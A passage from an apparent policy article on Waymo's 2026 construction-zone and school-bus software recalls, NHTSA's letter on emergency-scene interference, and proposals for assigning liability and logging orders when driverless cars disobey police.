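The November recall was at least Waymo's third attempt in 2026 to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. The last row of the table is based on press accounts of that recall, and the other rows are based on a recall report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 2 July.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
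| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 to 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Stopped freeway rides and began work on another remedy |

Waymo's second attempt, the June update, was supposed to help its cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight than other freeway hazards, slow down when they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

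A passenger can do little when such a fix fails. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone with warning lights and police in view. Police chased the car, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Thirteen events in 38 days led to the June recall, and eleven in 40 days led to the November one. The fleet grew by about 16 percent between the recalls, so the rate per car fell only somewhat, if at all. The comparison is rough because Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles the cars drove. It's also unclear whether the cars did better over the summer or the November count just starts in October.

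In its December 2025 filing with NHTSA for the school bus recall, Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, which led some of them to incorrectly determine that they were blocking the bus and should move on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour.

Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranked clearing the way above staying put. All affected cars had the fix by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Austin's school district recorded another violation on 1 December. The NTSB,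 the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more from 12 and 14 January 2026.

NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026 because most reported incidents came after the fix, and it is also asking what caused the later ones. They may not share the original cause, since investigators' preliminary finding in at least one January case pointed to a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo could have fixed the fault it described and still have cars passing school buses for other reasons.

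Recalls work best when one bad part causes the hazard. If a brake hose leaks, a mechanic replaces it and the brakes work again, so regulators can measure success by the share of cars repaired. Waymo's school bus recall succeeded by that measure, since every car had the update within 12 days. But installing an update doesn't show that it fixed the dangerous behaviour, which can come from the sensors, the predictions, the planner or a remote worker.

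A better measure would be how often the cars fail per encounter, but this takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the cars used to pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, and the company claims that an update has made this ten times rarer. If the true rate were still 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* encounters would be

(1 − 0.0001)^N.

This falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 encounters, so the company's vehicles would need to handle that many stopped buses in a row without a failure before it could be 95 percent confident of its claim. A large fleet might encounter that many in a school year, but it will rarely encounter a traffic officer who disappears behind a van, so the evidence for hand signals has to come mostly from staged tests.

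Recalls are still useful because they made Waymo explain in public what its software had done wrong, which companies seldom do otherwise. The process is weakest at the end. NHTSA could keep a software recall open until the company reports how often its cars have failed since the update, instead of reopening the question a year later.

### The federal letter of July 2026

NHTSA had already complained to the whole industry about driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked crews, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones (NHTSA, 2026).

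Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situations it encounters. An example is a car whose camera works but whose software can't interpret a flare. The concept weakens the defence that a car "behaved as designed", which DoorDash used for its robot at the police standoff. Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

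The letter was only a call to action. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and even jail, but he set no comparable penalty for companies. He promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions, and to use NHTSA's existing enforcement powers against any developer that didn't address serious problems.

NHTSA does not appear to have published any account of the meetings or of what the developers proposed. Before Waymo filed its hand-signal recall in November, it discussed with the agency how its cars should handle manual traffic control, and the meetings may have contributed to the recall. But the recall followed a crash in May, so Waymo might have filed it anyway.

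In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied the letter, NHTSA also said it was drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had begun work on performance standards. Federal law requires such standards to be objective, which in practice means that a test must give the same result whoever runs it. A standard could include a track test in which a truck briefly hides a dummy officer from a stopped car, but it could hardly require a car to "respond appropriately to police".

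### Three proposals for assigning responsibility

Notices, restrictions and recalls deal with the company's future behaviour, so they don't help someone whom a disobedient car has already injured. In the United States, that person may have to prove that the driving software was a defective product, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's code.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed treating the software as a driver that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would pay when the software breached that duty. A court would ask whether a careful human would have driven that way, and wouldn't need to find the faulty line of code. A company also couldn't defend one bad decision by showing that its fleet crashes less than people do, just as a motorist can't excuse running someone over by pointing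 to twenty years of safe driving.

The drawback is that a negligence claim requires an injury. The car that drove around the motorcycle officer in San Francisco disobeyed an order but hurt nobody, so nobody would have had much to sue for. A patient in a blocked ambulance would have to prove that the delay made their condition worse. The proposal would therefore help most after crashes, which are a small share of the cases of disobedience.

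The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how a vehicle drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can investigate, even if nobody was hurt, and can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation. The benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is close to Widen and Koopman's.

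The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, so a company facing accusations like those against Cruise might be prosecuted as well as lose its permit. Specialist inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. Under a 2018 British law, the vehicle's insurer pays a victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. These rules are largely untested, and the government was aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

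Both approaches depend on knowing what the car did and why, so a third proposal is to make companies log every order a car receives. The California DMV already requires a car to store its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company to keep the recording for three years. But if an officer stops a car and it drives off 45 seconds later and hits someone, the required recording might begin after the officer's signal. If the car doesn't hit anyone, the rules may not require a recording at all. The DMV can ask for data after a notice, but the section on notices doesn't require the company to keep it until then.

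A useful log would have an entry for each order, showing:

- when the software detected the order, and whether it came by gesture, voice, phone or geofencing message
- how the software interpreted it, and with what confidence
- any rule or goal that outweighed it
- what the car did, and what any remote assistant told it to do
- when the software treated the order as over, and why

With these entries, an investigator could tell whether the car misinterpreted an order or interpreted it correctly but gave it too low a priority. An order the car never detected would leave no entry, so the company would also have to keep the video. To limit the intrusion on passengers and passers-by, the company could keep only exterior footage of police and emergency scenes, and delete it after a few months unless someone reported a problem.

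### If the officer's order causes the crash

Suppose an officer at a junction with faulty traffic lights waves a driverless taxi through a red light. The taxi obeys and hits a cyclist who is crossing on green. In one version, the cyclist is in plain view of the car's sensors. In the other, a parked truck hides her from the car, and only the officer is in a position to see her.

| | The car could see the cyclist | Only the officer could see her |
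|---|---|---|
| California's notice | The company may get a notice, with no set penalty | Probably nobody, because the car followed a lawful order |
| Duty of care (Widen and Koopman) | The manufacturer pays, perhaps sharing the bill with the officer's employer | The officer's employer pays, unless the law gives it immunity |
| United Kingdom | The insurer pays the cyclist, and the regulator may penalise the company | The insurer probably still pays and can try to recover the money from the police, and the company probably escapes a penalty |
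| Logs alone | Nobody pays automatically, but the log shows that the car detected her | Nobody pays automatically, but the log shows the order and the blocked view |

Under Widen and Koopman's duty of care, the car should follow an officer's directions unless a careful driver would have noticed the danger. This rule gives manufacturers the most sensible incentive. Making them pay for every crash that results from obeying an officer would give them a reason to build cars that hesitate at every hand signal, and exempting them entirely would give them less reason to make the car check for cyclists before it obeys.

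The British scheme is better for the cyclist, particularly in the second version. American governments are often immune from claims over decisions officers make on duty, so she might get nothing under a duty of care alone. If an insurer paid first, she wouldn't have to wait for the company and the police to settle who was at fault.

California's notice works poorly for either version, because the officer best placed to write one is the officer who gave the order, and that officer has an interest in reporting that the car misread the signal. Sometimes the car will have misread it. If the officer was waving cross-street traffic through and the taxi responded as if the signal were meant for it, the company should answer for the crash under every scheme in the table. The log would show that the software classified the wave as an order to go, and the video would show which way the officer was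 facing.
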